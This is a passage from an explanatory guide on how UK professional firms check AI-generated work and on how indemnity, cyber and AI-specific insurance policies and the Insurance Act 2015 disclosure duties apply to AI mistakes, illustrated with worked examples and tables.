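### Keep a record of the output and the check

For important work, a useful record includes the date, the tool and version, the question, the AI's answer, the sources the checker opened, any corrections, and the reviewer's name. The record should be in the client's file because an employee may delete a chatbot's history or leave the firm.

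RICS requires a surveyor's written decision on the reliability of an AI output to cover any relevant assumptions, the main concerns about the output and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its intended purpose. Clients can ask for information about these decisions. Before using AI with a material impact, firms must tell clients in writing when and why they will use it. Their terms must explain how a client can seek redress and whether the client can opt out.

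The SRA is more flexible about the form of the record. Emails, file notes and time records can all be evidence of supervision, and firms don't need to record every informal conversation about a draft. The SRA suggests that supervisors who give feedback in tracked changes explain why they made each change. These explanations also help the firm learn whether a tool keeps making the same mistake.

A firm that doesn't record its checks may be unable to prove that it did everything else correctly. This tends to become a problem when a complaint arrives two years later and the reviewer remembers checking the letter but not what they compared it with. The records also help when an insurer asks about the firm's AI controls.

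### How many errors reach clients

Suppose a firm produces 5,000 documents a year and 1% contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 90% of the 50 errors, five reach clients. The firm then uses AI to triple its output without hiring more reviewers, who have to hurry and catch only 70% of the 150 errors. Now 45 reach clients, nine times as many.

| | Documents | Serious errors | Share caught | Errors that reach clients |
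|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5,000 | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| More documents, equally good review | 15,000 | 150 | 90% | 15 |
| More documents, hurried review | 15,000 | 150 | 70% | 45 |
| More documents, hurried review, half the error rate | 15,000 | 75 | 70% | 22 or 23 |

All these rates are assumptions, and real ones will vary with the tool, the task and the reviewer. The extra volume accounts for ten of the 40 additional errors, and the hurried review for the other 30. When the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 70%, the share they miss triples. Even if AI halved the error rate, more than four times as many errors would reach clients as before.

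A firm can estimate its own error rate by having an experienced person slowly recheck a random sample of drafts against the sources. To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, it can put known errors into test documents and count how many they find. If they catch 14 out of 20, the estimate is 70%, though with so small a test the true figure could easily be 10 or 20 points higher or lower. The firm must keep the test documents away from clients.

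### Whether checking removes the benefit of AI

The Lloyd's Market Association objected in its survey report that firms can't get the full benefit of AI if people must constantly oversee its output, because the purpose of AI is to use computing speed to overcome human limitations. For example, a firm saves no time if a solicitor spends an hour checking a summary that would have taken an hour to write.

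The objection is right about some tasks, but checking is often quicker than doing the work. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG, in which a large percentage of regular AI users saved at least a working day a week. If a surveyor saves eight hours and spends three of them on checks, five remain, so a firm that counts all eight as profit is ignoring the time spent checking.

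Firms can also check in proportion to risk. Suppose the firm with 15,000 documents has 1,500 hours for review. A quick check takes six minutes and catches 70% of errors, while a careful one takes 30 minutes and catches 90%. An error in one of the 2,000 high-risk documents costs £50,000, while an error in one of the other 13,000 costs £500. The firm could give every document a quick check, or it could check the high-risk documents carefully, give 5,000 routine ones a quick check and leave 8,000 unchecked.

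| | Check everything quickly | Check by risk |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk errors that reach clients | 6 | 2 |
| Routine errors that reach clients | 39 | 95 |
| Total cost of errors | £319,500 | £147,500 |

Checking documents according to their risk lets through more than twice as many errors but costs less than half as much. This comparison depends on these invented costs and on the firm knowing which documents are high-risk. It could also be wrong if one fault affects thousands of routine letters, as with the SRA's lease template.

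Regulators let firms check only a sample of some work. When firms use AI to automate output or produce it in high volumes, RICS thinks it is generally unnecessary to examine every item, but firms must check random samples at regular intervals. The SRA accepts that a small sample may be reasonable for standardised, low-risk work, as long as it includes work the employee didn't ask the supervisor to look at. The SRA would not accept a small sample for large volumes of high-risk work, and expects firms to pay for enough supervision.

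Tax advisers may have less freedom. ACCA's *New PCRT guidance issued* calls for safeguards against "unrestricted or unchecked use" of AI, and *Tax Adviser* tells firms to properly review all AI-assisted work. Leaving 8,000 tax letters unread would seem to go against that advice, though reviewing a routine letter could take much less time than reviewing a complicated opinion.

Samples also need to be larger than many people expect. If 1% of documents contain an error, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one. It takes about 300 documents to raise the chance to 95%, and even then the reviewer has to recognise the error. A clean sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe. A more common error, such as an outdated tax rate that affects half of all letters, would almost certainly appear in the first ten.

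## Reading a policy to see whether it covers AI mistakes

A PI policy can cover an AI mistake without mentioning AI. The insuring clause describes the liability the policy covers, and the exclusions remove some of it. Endorsements, often at the back of the document, can change either, so a firm that reads only the main booklet may miss an AI exclusion the insurer added at the last renewal.

Suppose an engineering consultancy uses an AI tool to size the steel beams for a warehouse roof. The tool specifies beams that are too light, and the engineer doesn't check the calculation. The roof doesn't collapse, but the warehouse owner has to spend £200,000 strengthening it and claims the money from the consultancy.

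### The insuring clause

An insuring clause may cover only negligence, often in a phrase such as "negligent act, error or omission", or it may cover "civil liability", which is wider. Either kind should cover the roof claim, because a competent engineer would have checked the beams. The clause doesn't need to mention AI, or other tools such as spreadsheets, to cover mistakes made with them.

The difference matters when a firm breaks a contract without being careless. Suppose the owner's contract banned AI, but the supplier of the consultancy's ordinary design software switched on an AI feature in an update without telling anyone. The engineer checked the result as thoroughly as a good engineer would, but the fault was too obscure to find. The owner might lose a claim for negligence but win one for breach of contract. A civil liability policy would probably pay for the breach, unless an exclusion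 applied, but a negligence policy might not.

The policy also describes the firm's business and covers only work that fits that description. If the consultancy started selling clients access to its own beam-sizing chatbot, the insurer could say that this was supplying software, not engineering advice. In *Silent AI cover*, an article for the law firm Kennedys, Wilhelm (2025) warns that AI tools blur the line between professional and product liability as they take on advisory roles. The consultancy should ask the insurer to add the chatbot to the description before launching it.

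### Relying on a policy that doesn't mention AI

"Silent AI" is AI risk under a policy that neither expressly covers nor expressly excludes it. The name comes from "silent cyber", a similar problem insurers had with cyber losses under policies written for other risks. That problem became prominent after the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, and Lloyd's then pushed insurers to expressly cover or exclude cyber risk, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

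Many lawyers think silent policies already cover a good deal of AI liability. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that existing liability insurance covers AI liability and that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Hogan Lovells' *Insuring AI risks* lists professional indemnity among the standard policies that may provide silent cover.

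The US law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that cover normally depends on the kind of claim, not on the technology involved. The warehouse owner's complaint is about weak beams, so it is an engineering claim whether or not the engineer used AI. English law also helps the engineering firm, because an insurer that relies on an exclusion has to prove that it applies.

Wilhelm is less confident, and warns that insurers may argue that an AI claim falls outside the policy. They may ask how the firm used the tool, to see whether there was a "human error" that the policy might cover. This argument looks weak in most negligence cases, because to win, the client must prove that somebody at the firm was careless, and that carelessness is the human error. The argument would be stronger if the firm was liable without anybody being at fault.

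A more serious weakness of silent cover is that it may not last. PI policies are claims-made, so the wording in force when the claim arrives normally applies. If the consultancy designs the roof in 2026 under a silent policy, its insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2028, and the owner first complains later that year, the exclusion applies to the 2026 work.

Insurers have a reason to make such changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes their exposure to AI agents as largely unpriced, so they may be covering a risk they haven't charged for. Fenwick adds that an insurer can narrow cover by revising a definition, without adding a clause headed "AI exclusion" that the buyer would notice. A policy that doesn't mention AI is reasonable protection against this year's claims, but the firm needs to compare the wording again at every renewal.

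#### RAND's study of insurers' silence

The think tank RAND published the most detailed study of the question, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, on 16 September 2026. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read policy forms that American insurers had filed with state regulators, along with lawsuits, incident databases and state laws. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and most do neither, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026). The same insurer can take different positions in different types of insurance.

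RAND concludes that when a policy doesn't mention AI, cover remains possible but disputes are more likely. Whether a claim is covered may depend on wording written without AI in mind, and on how old exclusions apply to new kinds of loss.

The study used insurers' filings to identify those with exclusions but inferred the silent group by elimination, so it is better evidence that exclusions exist than of how many policies are silent. The filings also come from insurers licensed by a US state (the "admitted" market), so they are of little use for judging PI policies sold in London.

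Few court decisions settle whether a policy covers AI mistakes, because most of the generative AI lawsuits RAND examined concern intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) calls the industry's response a retreat. RAND's findings suggest the response is more mixed, with some insurers adding cover and others removing it.

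### AI exclusions

The best-known AI exclusions are in American general liability insurance, roughly equivalent to UK public liability insurance. That insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so its exclusions have little effect on claims over bad advice.

#### US general liability policies

Verisk, whose ISO business writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions in January 2026. The main form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 is for policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

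A form like CG 40 47 would make little difference to the £200,000 claim, because general liability insurance isn't designed to pay for correcting a faulty design. The form could matter a great deal if the warehouse were in Ohio and its roof had fallen on a forklift driver.

Hinton reports that ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. The share with ISO's AI exclusions may be lower, because insurers choose whether to add them, and RAND has no data on how many have. In April, Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) told policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption. A month later, The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) noted that not all insurers had adopted the exclusions.

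#### US errors and omissions policies

The American insurer Berkley wrote the broadest published exclusion for its E&O (the US equivalent of PI), directors' and fiduciary liability policies. It removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text.

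Those last words mean that the insured firm needn't have used AI at all. If a steel manufacturer's AI system published the wrong strength for a beam, and an engineer copied the figure from the catalogue, Berkley could argue that the exclusion applies. The clause also lists failing to detect AI content made by somebody else, so a solicitor fooled by an AI-generated passport could lose cover. Inadequate AI training and any promise made through a chatbot are on the list too.

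The definition of AI is almost as broad. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which probably includes the predictive text in an email program. The National Law Review article predicts disputes because few of the brokers, claims handlers and judges who must apply the definition know how such systems work.

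Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026) quotes another exclusion, from an actual policy that it doesn't identify. This exclusion is limited to the insured firm's own use of generative AI, but it applies to any claim "in any way involving" that use. Suppose the engineer had sized the beams incorrectly by hand, then used a chatbot to tidy the report's grammar. The claim would arguably involve the firm's use of AI even though the chatbot had nothing to do with the mistake.

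Haynes Boone suggests asking the insurer to delete the exclusion or, failing that, to replace the linking words with "for", so that the policy excludes only claims for the negligent use of AI. This would restore cover for the engineer's own error but not for an error by the tool, which is the more important half of the problem.

Architects and engineers face more specific exclusions. Leung and colleagues report that some specialist American insurers began excluding AI-generated specifications, code and drawings from design professionals' E&O policies in January 2026. The insurers cited research that found hallucination rates of 20–33% and 58–88% in AI answers. But that research tested legal and general-purpose AI, so it is weak evidence about structural drawings.

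| Exclusion | Insurance | Which AI use | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk's forms | US general liability | Generative AI | Optional, with no data on take-up |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | US E&O, directors' and fiduciary liability | Almost any AI, used by anyone | One insurer's form, with no figures on its use |
| Clause quoted by Haynes Boone | Unnamed | Generative AI used by the insured | One known example |
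| Design professionals' exclusions | US E&O for architects and engineers | AI-generated specifications, code and drawings | Some specialist insurers |

Some E&O policies have broad AI exclusions, but nobody seems to have counted how many firms have one. Insurance Day reported that at least three insurers had applied "very broad" AI exclusions to several types of insurance, including E&O. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, said in November that they were spreading. That title goes further than the known evidence, because RAND found most insurers silent on AI. Some brokers also oppose broad exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, said one could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

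#### UK professional indemnity policies

British insurers seem to be moving towards express cover for AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some were using it to replace implied cover, while American insurers remained focused on exclusions. There doesn't appear to be a published example of a broad AI exclusion in a mainstream UK PI policy. This is somewhat reassuring, but insurers don't publish the endorsements they negotiate with individual firms.

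Hiscox added express AI cover to its PI policy for technology businesses in 2025. *Hiscox adds affirmative AI cover to PI offering for technology firms* (Delaney, 2025) reports that it applies to firms that use AI in their daily work as well as those that build it for clients. In June 2026, CFC announced AI wording for seven policies, including professional liability (CFC, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported in September that Beazley had confirmed AI cover in its cyber and technology E&O policies. Technology firms therefore have the clearest wording so far, and a surveyor's or accountant's policy may not include it.

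A policy that expressly covers AI can protect a firm less than one that doesn't mention it. Fenwick warns that an endorsement may limit protection to the situations it lists. CFC says its wording deals with hallucination, AI-generated content and "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. If a policy covered only those three, the consultancy would have to argue about whether an undersized beam is a hallucination. An endorsement is safer if it confirms that the insuring clause applies "whether or not" the firm used AI.

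An older exclusion could unintentionally affect more British firms. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* says PI policies commonly exclude cases where a contract limits the insurer's right to recover its money from someone else. If the beam tool's supplier caps its liability at £6,000, the insurer could cite this exclusion to refuse to pay the £200,000.

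Such a clause may not mention AI, so searching the policy for "artificial intelligence" could miss it. The buyer should look for "waiver", "recovery" and "subrogation", the legal term for the insurer pursuing somebody else in the firm's name. Browne Jacobson suggests an endorsement if the insurer doesn't mean to exclude AI mistakes in this way.

### Where PI ends and cyber insurance begins

AI mistakes and cyber risks came first and second in Everywhen's survey, but a policy may treat an AI mistake as a cyber risk. The Lloyd's Market Association reviewed its model cyber clauses in 2024 and concluded that AI is a kind of software, so it falls within the clauses' usual definition of "Computer System". That definition includes systems owned or operated by the insured "or any other party", so it would include a chatbot the firm rents from another company.

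Many PI policies contain a cyber exclusion. Its effect on the £200,000 roof claim depends on what the exclusion says about computer systems.

| The PI policy excludes losses from | Would it pay for the roof? |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and malware | Yes, because nobody attacked the tool |
| The failure of a computer system | Probably, after an argument |
| Any error in using a computer system | Probably not |

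With the middle wording, the insurer could call the wrong beam size a software failure. The consultancy would reply that the tool ran normally and that the loss came from an engineer who didn't check the beam size. That reply is stronger if the exclusion applies only to losses "directly" caused by the failure than if it says "directly or indirectly".

Some property insurance clauses use wording like that in the last row, which makes sense for a factory owner insuring machines. In a PI policy, the same wording would remove cover for a mistyped spreadsheet as well as an AI error, and nearly all professional work now involves a computer. A court might hesitate to read the clause so literally that it made the policy useless, but the firm would have to pay for a lawsuit to get a ruling.

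The Lloyd's Market Association grades its clauses by how much AI risk they could leave with the insurer. A full cyber exclusion is "low", an exclusion that restores some of the cover is "medium", and full cover is "high". PI buyers with a cyber exclusion should look for a "write-back", the part that restores cover. Ideally it exempts clients' claims over professional services from the exclusion.

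A separate cyber policy may not fill the gap. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now, but says it wasn't designed for every liability arising from AI output. Beazley's new cyber wording covers earnings lost when a company has to shut down an AI system and allegations that its use of AI broke regulations, according to Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026), but neither would compensate the warehouse owner.

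The boundary is harder to draw when one event causes both kinds of loss. Suppose an attack disables the beam tool for a week. The consultancy's lost fees belong under cyber insurance. If the consultancy also misses a deadline and a client claims compensation, that claim belongs under PI, unless the PI policy excludes system failures. If the attacker instead secretly changed the tool's data so that it gave the wrong beam size, the PI insurer might blame the attack, while the cyber insurer might blame the engineering.

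Chubb suggests asking at renewal which policy covers a customer's loss caused by AI output. A firm will get a more useful answer if it describes a specific example, such as the roof, and asks both insurers to reply in writing. Buying PI and cyber cover from the same insurer also helps, since that insurer can't claim that a competitor's policy should cover the loss.

### Costs that may fall outside the policy

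Even when the insurer accepts a claim, the firm may have to pay some of the bill. The treatment below is typical, but policy wordings differ.

| Cost | Usual treatment | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of fees | Often excluded | Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report with invented references |
| Fines and penalties | Usually excluded, and the law may forbid insuring them | A regulator fines a firm for letting staff send unchecked AI advice |
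| Costs orders against the lawyer personally | Depends on the wording and the lawyer's conduct | In Ayinde, the barrister and the law centre each had to pay £2,000 |
| Promises beyond reasonable care | Often excluded, unless the firm would have been liable anyway | A firm guarantees that its AI review will be 98% accurate |

Insurers exclude refunds because a firm could otherwise do bad work, return the fee and have the insurer replace it. If the consultancy had refunded its £12,000 fee for the roof design as well as compensating the owner, it would probably have to bear the £12,000 itself. But the same amount can sometimes count as damages, for instance when a client has to pay another engineer £12,000 to redo the work. The firm should agree with its insurer how to describe a payment before making it.

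An English court can make a "wasted costs order" against a lawyer whose improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused unnecessary legal costs. The payment compensates another party, so a civil liability policy may cover it. An order to pay a regulator's costs in a disciplinary case is less likely to be covered. Many of the orders over fake citations have been small enough to fall within a firm's excess, so the firm would pay them itself whatever the policy's wording.

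Guarantees can cause larger gaps in cover. If the consultancy had guaranteed that the roof would carry a certain weight of snow, a negligence policy wouldn't normally cover a claim based on that promise alone. A civil liability policy might, but it may exclude liability that exists only because of a guarantee. If the engineer was also careless, the exclusion often wouldn't apply to the part of the claim based on that carelessness.

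### What insurers must cover for solicitors

Solicitors in England and Wales have more protection than most professionals because their regulator dictates much of the policy. A law firm's compulsory £2 million or £3 million of cover must meet the Solicitors Regulation Authority's minimum terms, which require cover for civil liability arising from the firm's legal practice and list the only exclusions the insurer may use.

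That list includes most bodily injury and property damage, employment disputes, fines and the firm's own trading debts. An insurer can also refuse to cover a dishonest solicitor, but must still cover the innocent partners. AI is not on the list, so an insurer that put Berkley's exclusion into the compulsory layer couldn't use it to refuse a client's claim over an invented case or a misread lease, because the minimum terms override any stricter wording.

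The minimum terms have allowed a cyber exclusion since 2021, but it can't reduce the cover for civil liability to clients. The insurer can refuse to pay for repairing the firm's computers, for example, but not for compensating a client whose money the firm sent to a fraudster. Whether a chatbot counts as a computer system therefore matters much less to a solicitor than to an engineer.

Insurers can still rely on the permitted exclusions in some cases. In Impact Funding v AIG (2016), a lender that had funded expenses for a law firm's clients sued the firm for breaking their agreement. The Supreme Court held that the firm's insurer didn't have to pay, because the agreement was a contract for services to the firm. A law firm that had to compensate an AI supplier for breaking its subscription terms would probably not be covered either.

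Larger firms also buy extra insurance above the compulsory layer, and this doesn't have to follow the minimum terms. Suppose a firm has £3 million of compulsory cover and another £7 million above it, and the upper policy excludes AI. If an AI mistake in a company sale costs a client £5 million, the compulsory insurer pays the first £3 million, less any excess, and the firm has to pay the other £2 million itself. Partners who have checked only the compulsory policy could easily miss the exclusion.

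ICAEW also sets minimum policy wording for accountants, but a management consultant with no regulator has only the cover written into the policy. Engineers and consultants therefore have more reason than solicitors to read every exclusion.

### Policies written for AI

Several companies now sell insurance specifically for AI losses. Leung and colleagues compared 26 products, existing types of insurance and exclusions, and found that managing general agents backed by other insurers dominate the new market. Sellers claim that eight products cover hallucination, more than for any other risk.

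| Product | What triggers payment | Limit | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI Liability | Liability caused by an AI error | Up to $25 million | Insurers including Chaucer and Axis Capital |
| AIUC AI Liability | Liability caused by the failure of an AI agent | Up to $50 million | Lloyd's or other syndicates |
| Munich Re aiSure | An AI system performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Depends on the guarantee | Munich Re, with Mosaic |

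AIUC ties its cover to an audit of the AI system. Munich Re's aiSure, offered since 2018, suits AI suppliers better than their customers. For example, the company that makes the beam tool could guarantee the tool's accuracy, and Munich Re would pay if it fell short. Newer products include Testudo's liability policy, which a Lloyd's-backed agent began selling in January 2026, and one for small businesses that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched in March.

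The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, not the policies themselves. If a company's website says its product covers hallucination, Leung and colleagues count that as cover, and they warn that a study of actual wordings would find substantially less cover. A buyer should ask for the policy wording and test it against a realistic claim.

A professional firm mainly needs to know what such a policy would add to its PI insurance. The table applies each policy to the roof, assuming that no other exclusion applies and that the AI policy covers this kind of work.

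| What went wrong | PI with no AI exclusion | PI excluding claims "in any way involving" AI | AI liability policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tool undersized the beams and the engineer missed it | Pays | Doesn't pay | Probably pays |
| The engineer undersized them, and AI only corrected the report's grammar | Pays | May not pay | Doesn't pay |
| The engineer undersized them without using AI | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay |

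A firm whose PI policy has no AI exclusion would mostly be buying the same cover twice if it added a separate AI policy. Having two policies can even delay payment if the terms of each require the other to pay first. A separate policy makes more sense for a firm that can't get an AI exclusion removed, or one that sells AI tools as well as advice. But it doesn't necessarily cover everything that a broad exclusion removes. If AI only corrected the grammar in advice that turned out to be wrong, the PI insurer may refuse the claim because AI was involved, and the AI insurer may refuse it because AI didn't cause the mistake.

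Staff use of AI without permission is another gap. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covers this "shadow AI", and several exclusions that apply to it. A PI policy with no AI exclusion may well cover an employee who secretly pasted a calculation into a free chatbot, since employee carelessness is one of the main things it insures. Most UK firms are therefore better off asking their PI insurer to confirm AI cover in writing before paying for a separate policy.

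## Telling the insurer about AI use, and what it does to the price

Even when a policy covers AI mistakes, the insurer may be able to reduce or refuse a claim if the firm described its AI use badly when it bought the policy. The Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys insurance. The duty applies again at each renewal and when the firm changes its policy mid-term, though a mid-term change only requires it to present changes in the risk that are relevant to that change.

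Suppose a ten-person HR consultancy pays £12,000 a year for PI insurance. Its consultants use AI to draft staff handbooks, then check the drafts. Its website also has a chatbot that answers clients' questions about employment law, and nobody reads the answers before they go to clients.

### What the firm has to disclose

A firm must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it "would influence the judgement of a prudent insurer" about whether to take the risk and on what terms. The Act's examples include "special or unusual facts" and anything people in that type of insurance and business would generally expect a firm to mention.

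The chatbot is probably material, because unchecked advice carries a different risk from advice that a consultant has checked. The handbooks are less clear. Unless the insurer asks, a firm doesn't have to disclose common knowledge, or things that an insurer of such firms should know in the ordinary course of business. The Lloyd's Market Association cites a survey in which 70% of accountants used generative AI at least monthly, so an accountant's insurer would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect AI first drafts. But if the insurer asks about AI, the firm has to include ordinary uses in its answer.

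The Act treats a firm as knowing whatever its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. The firm "ought to know" anything a reasonable search would have revealed, including information its staff or agents hold. In a ten-person firm, a director could ask everyone in a morning which AI tools they use, so a reasonable search probably includes asking them. A director who suspects that a colleague pastes client letters into a free chatbot, and deliberately avoids asking, counts as knowing about it.

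Some insurers and brokers want to know how the firm searched for information. In its *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form*, Marsh asks each law firm applying for cover to name the people whose knowledge counts and to outline how it gathered its information.

#### When the form doesn't mention AI

Hera Indemnity's *Proposal Form for Solicitors* (May 2025), which is on Everywhen's website, has 12 pages on matters such as conveyancing and fraud prevention but no question about AI. Even so, whoever signs it declares that the firm has disclosed "all facts which are likely to influence the Insurer", and accepts that the firm should disclose any fact it is unsure about. Later editions may differ.

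The consultancy should mention its chatbot even if the form doesn't ask about AI. A firm doesn't have to disclose information that the insurer has waived, but it would have a weak argument that the insurer waived information about AI by not asking for it if the form has a general declaration like Hera's, or asks for any other material information, as Marsh's does. Other things worth disclosing include AI agents that act for clients, AI tools that the firm sells, and any promise to clients about the accuracy of AI work.

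The Act accepts a less detailed disclosure if it gives a prudent insurer enough information to realise that it should ask more questions. One sentence saying that a chatbot advises clients without review would probably be enough.

Insurers may now hear from firms less often. Shahid reports Howden figures showing that 44% of law firms chose policies longer than 12 months in April 2026, up from 9% in 2023. The Act doesn't require a firm to report new AI tools in the middle of a policy unless it asks to change the cover, but the policy may. A firm with an 18-month policy should check its terms before it launches a chatbot.

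### What a careless omission costs

Suppose the consultancy doesn't tell its insurer about the chatbot, and the chatbot then tells a client that it can make 40 people redundant without consulting them. The client has to compensate its former staff and claims £400,000 from the consultancy. The insurer shows that it would have charged £16,000 instead of £12,000 if it had known about the chatbot.

If the omission was careless, the insurer may reduce the claim in proportion to the premium:

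share of claim paid = premium charged ÷ premium with full disclosure = £12,000 ÷ £16,000 = 75%

The insurer pays £300,000, and the consultancy must pay the other £100,000 because of a £4,000 difference in premium. The reduction doesn't depend on what caused the claim, so the insurer could still pay only 75% if a consultant had given the same wrong advice without using AI.

The official notes to the Insurance Act 2015 describe several other remedies. The table applies them to the £400,000 claim and ignores the policy's ordinary excess.

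| What the insurer would have done, or what the firm did | Remedy | Payment on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Charged £16,000 | Reduce the claim in proportion | £300,000 |
| Raised the excess by £20,000 | Apply the higher excess | £380,000 |
| Charged £16,000 and raised the excess by £20,000 | Apply the excess, then pay 75% of the rest | £285,000 |
| Excluded the chatbot's advice | Apply the exclusion | £0 |
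| Refused to insure the firm | Avoid the policy, refuse all claims and return the premium | £0 |
| The firm's omission was deliberate or reckless | Avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium | £0 |

An insurer that "avoids" a policy treats it as if it had never existed, so the consultancy would also lose its cover for every other claim that year.

The insurer has no remedy unless it can show that it would have refused the risk or offered different terms. It must also prove any allegation that the omission was deliberate or reckless. An insurer might struggle to prove the £16,000 figure if it never asked about AI and had no method for pricing it. Evidence that it had charged other firms more for similar chatbots would help.

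Airmic, a UK association for people who manage risk and insurance, has published a sample clause that lets a firm pay the missing premium instead. The consultancy would pay £4,000 and receive the full £400,000. The consultancy would have to agree the clause with the insurer in advance, and the clause wouldn't help if the insurer would have refused to cover the risk.

Solicitors have better protection. Under their regulator's minimum terms, the insurer can't avoid a law firm's compulsory cover or reduce a claim because of non-disclosure, even if it was fraudulent. A law firm that carelessly failed to mention the same chatbot would therefore get the full £400,000. The insurer may seek reimbursement from anyone who knowingly or recklessly committed or condoned the non-disclosure. The ordinary remedies can still apply to any cover above the compulsory amount.

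### What underwriters ask

In September 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association published *The impact of artificial intelligence on the international E&O market*, a report with nine questions for underwriters. It describes the list as illustrative and incomplete. The reasons in the right-hand column are inferences.

| Question, in short | Why an insurer might ask |
|---|---|
| What is AI for, and where does the firm consider it unsuitable? | A wrong email matters less than wrong advice |
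| How did the firm choose its tools, and did it review their terms? | A supplier may claim rights over client data |
| Do all staff have an acceptable use policy, and does the firm update it? | Staff may use tools the firm hasn't approved |
| What data goes into the models? | A leak could lead to a claim for breach of confidence |
| How does the firm train staff and check output? | Good checks stop errors before they reach clients |
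| Does the firm disclose its use of AI correctly to clients and others? | A client who didn't know may be more likely to complain |
| Does the firm have cyber insurance with an "other insurance" clause? | Each insurer may expect the other to pay |
| How does the firm bill for AI work, and has this changed? | Fees may stop being a good measure of risk |
| Has the client signed a contract that confirms AI use and limits liability? | A limit could reduce the size of a claim |

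The question about billing matters because insurers often base premiums on fee income. Suppose the consultancy uses AI to write 300 handbooks a year instead of 100, and halves its price for each. Its income from handbooks rises by 50%, but three times as many handbooks could contain an error.

The Lloyd's Market Association expects many coverage disputes to depend on whether the firm made a fair presentation of its risk and on what the underwriter asked. A clear question about AI therefore helps the insurer too, because the firm can't later say that the insurer showed no interest in the subject.

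Browne Jacobson suggests more specific questions for different professions. An insurer could ask construction firms whether their AI tools recognise that two materials may be safe separately but not together. It could ask accountants how they make sure a tool applies current tax law, and law firms whether their clients have agreed to the use of AI.

#### What the forms ask in practice

Real forms can be much less demanding. The risk management section of Marsh's form asks law firms whether they have a policy on AI, particularly generative AI, and requests "brief details". The same form has roughly ten questions about work on buildings covered by the Building Safety Act 2022. A firm that uses AI every day but has no policy could truthfully answer "no", and the insurer would learn very little about its AI use.

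This fits what brokers say about the solicitors' market. Marc Rowson of Lockton told Shahid that AI was the most notable addition to proposal forms, but that the insurers asking about it wanted a summary, not "forensic questioning". John Wooldridge of Howden said most insurers would accept a short declaration instead of a long form.

By contrast, Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, say that insurers now want detailed information about how companies deploy and control AI, and that underwriters are beginning to send questionnaires about staff training and human review. The lawyers are discussing companies in general, so their account and the brokers' could both be right. For a small law firm, the brokers are probably the better guide, since they handle these forms at every renewal.

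### A good answer and a poor one

A fair presentation must be reasonably clear and accessible. The official notes to the Insurance Act 2015 say this rules out both "data dumps" of undigested information and an "overly brief or cryptic" presentation. The consultancy would be dumping data if it sent 80 pages of software manuals and mentioned the chatbot on page 63. The poor answers below are too brief or cryptic.

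| Subject | Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | "We use AI to improve efficiency." | "Seven consultants use AI to draft handbooks and letters. A chatbot on our website answers about 200 client questions a month." |
| Checks | "All output is checked." | "A named consultant checks every handbook and letter against current law. Clients see the chatbot's answers before we do, and a director reviews 50 of them a month." |
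| Limits | "Staff use AI responsibly." | "Staff may not use AI to calculate tribunal deadlines or put client data into tools we haven't approved." |
| Known problems | "None." | "In March the chatbot gave two clients an outdated notice period. We corrected both answers the next day." |

The most dangerous of the poor answers is "All output is checked", because it is false. Material statements of fact must be substantially correct, and a director who knew about the chatbot when signing the form would struggle to argue that the mistake was merely careless. The better answer admits a weakness and might raise the premium, but it would protect the £400,000.

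The Act requires only good faith for statements about the future. The consultancy can say that it expects to be reviewing every chatbot answer by June, as long as it believes this, but it shouldn't describe the planned review as if it already existed.

Zarina Lawley of Miller Insurance advises law firms to mention their policies, procedures, risk controls and training when they renew. Firms should describe only controls they can maintain. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* describes endorsements that make AI governance a condition of cover. Under such an endorsement, the insurer might refuse a claim in October if the director had stopped reviewing the chatbot's answers in August.

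The firm should also keep a copy of everything it sends. According to the official notes to the Insurance Act 2015, all the information an insurer receives before the contract begins forms part of the presentation. An email to an underwriter about the chatbot could therefore help the firm years later, even if the form never mentioned AI.

### Why prices are falling while concern rises

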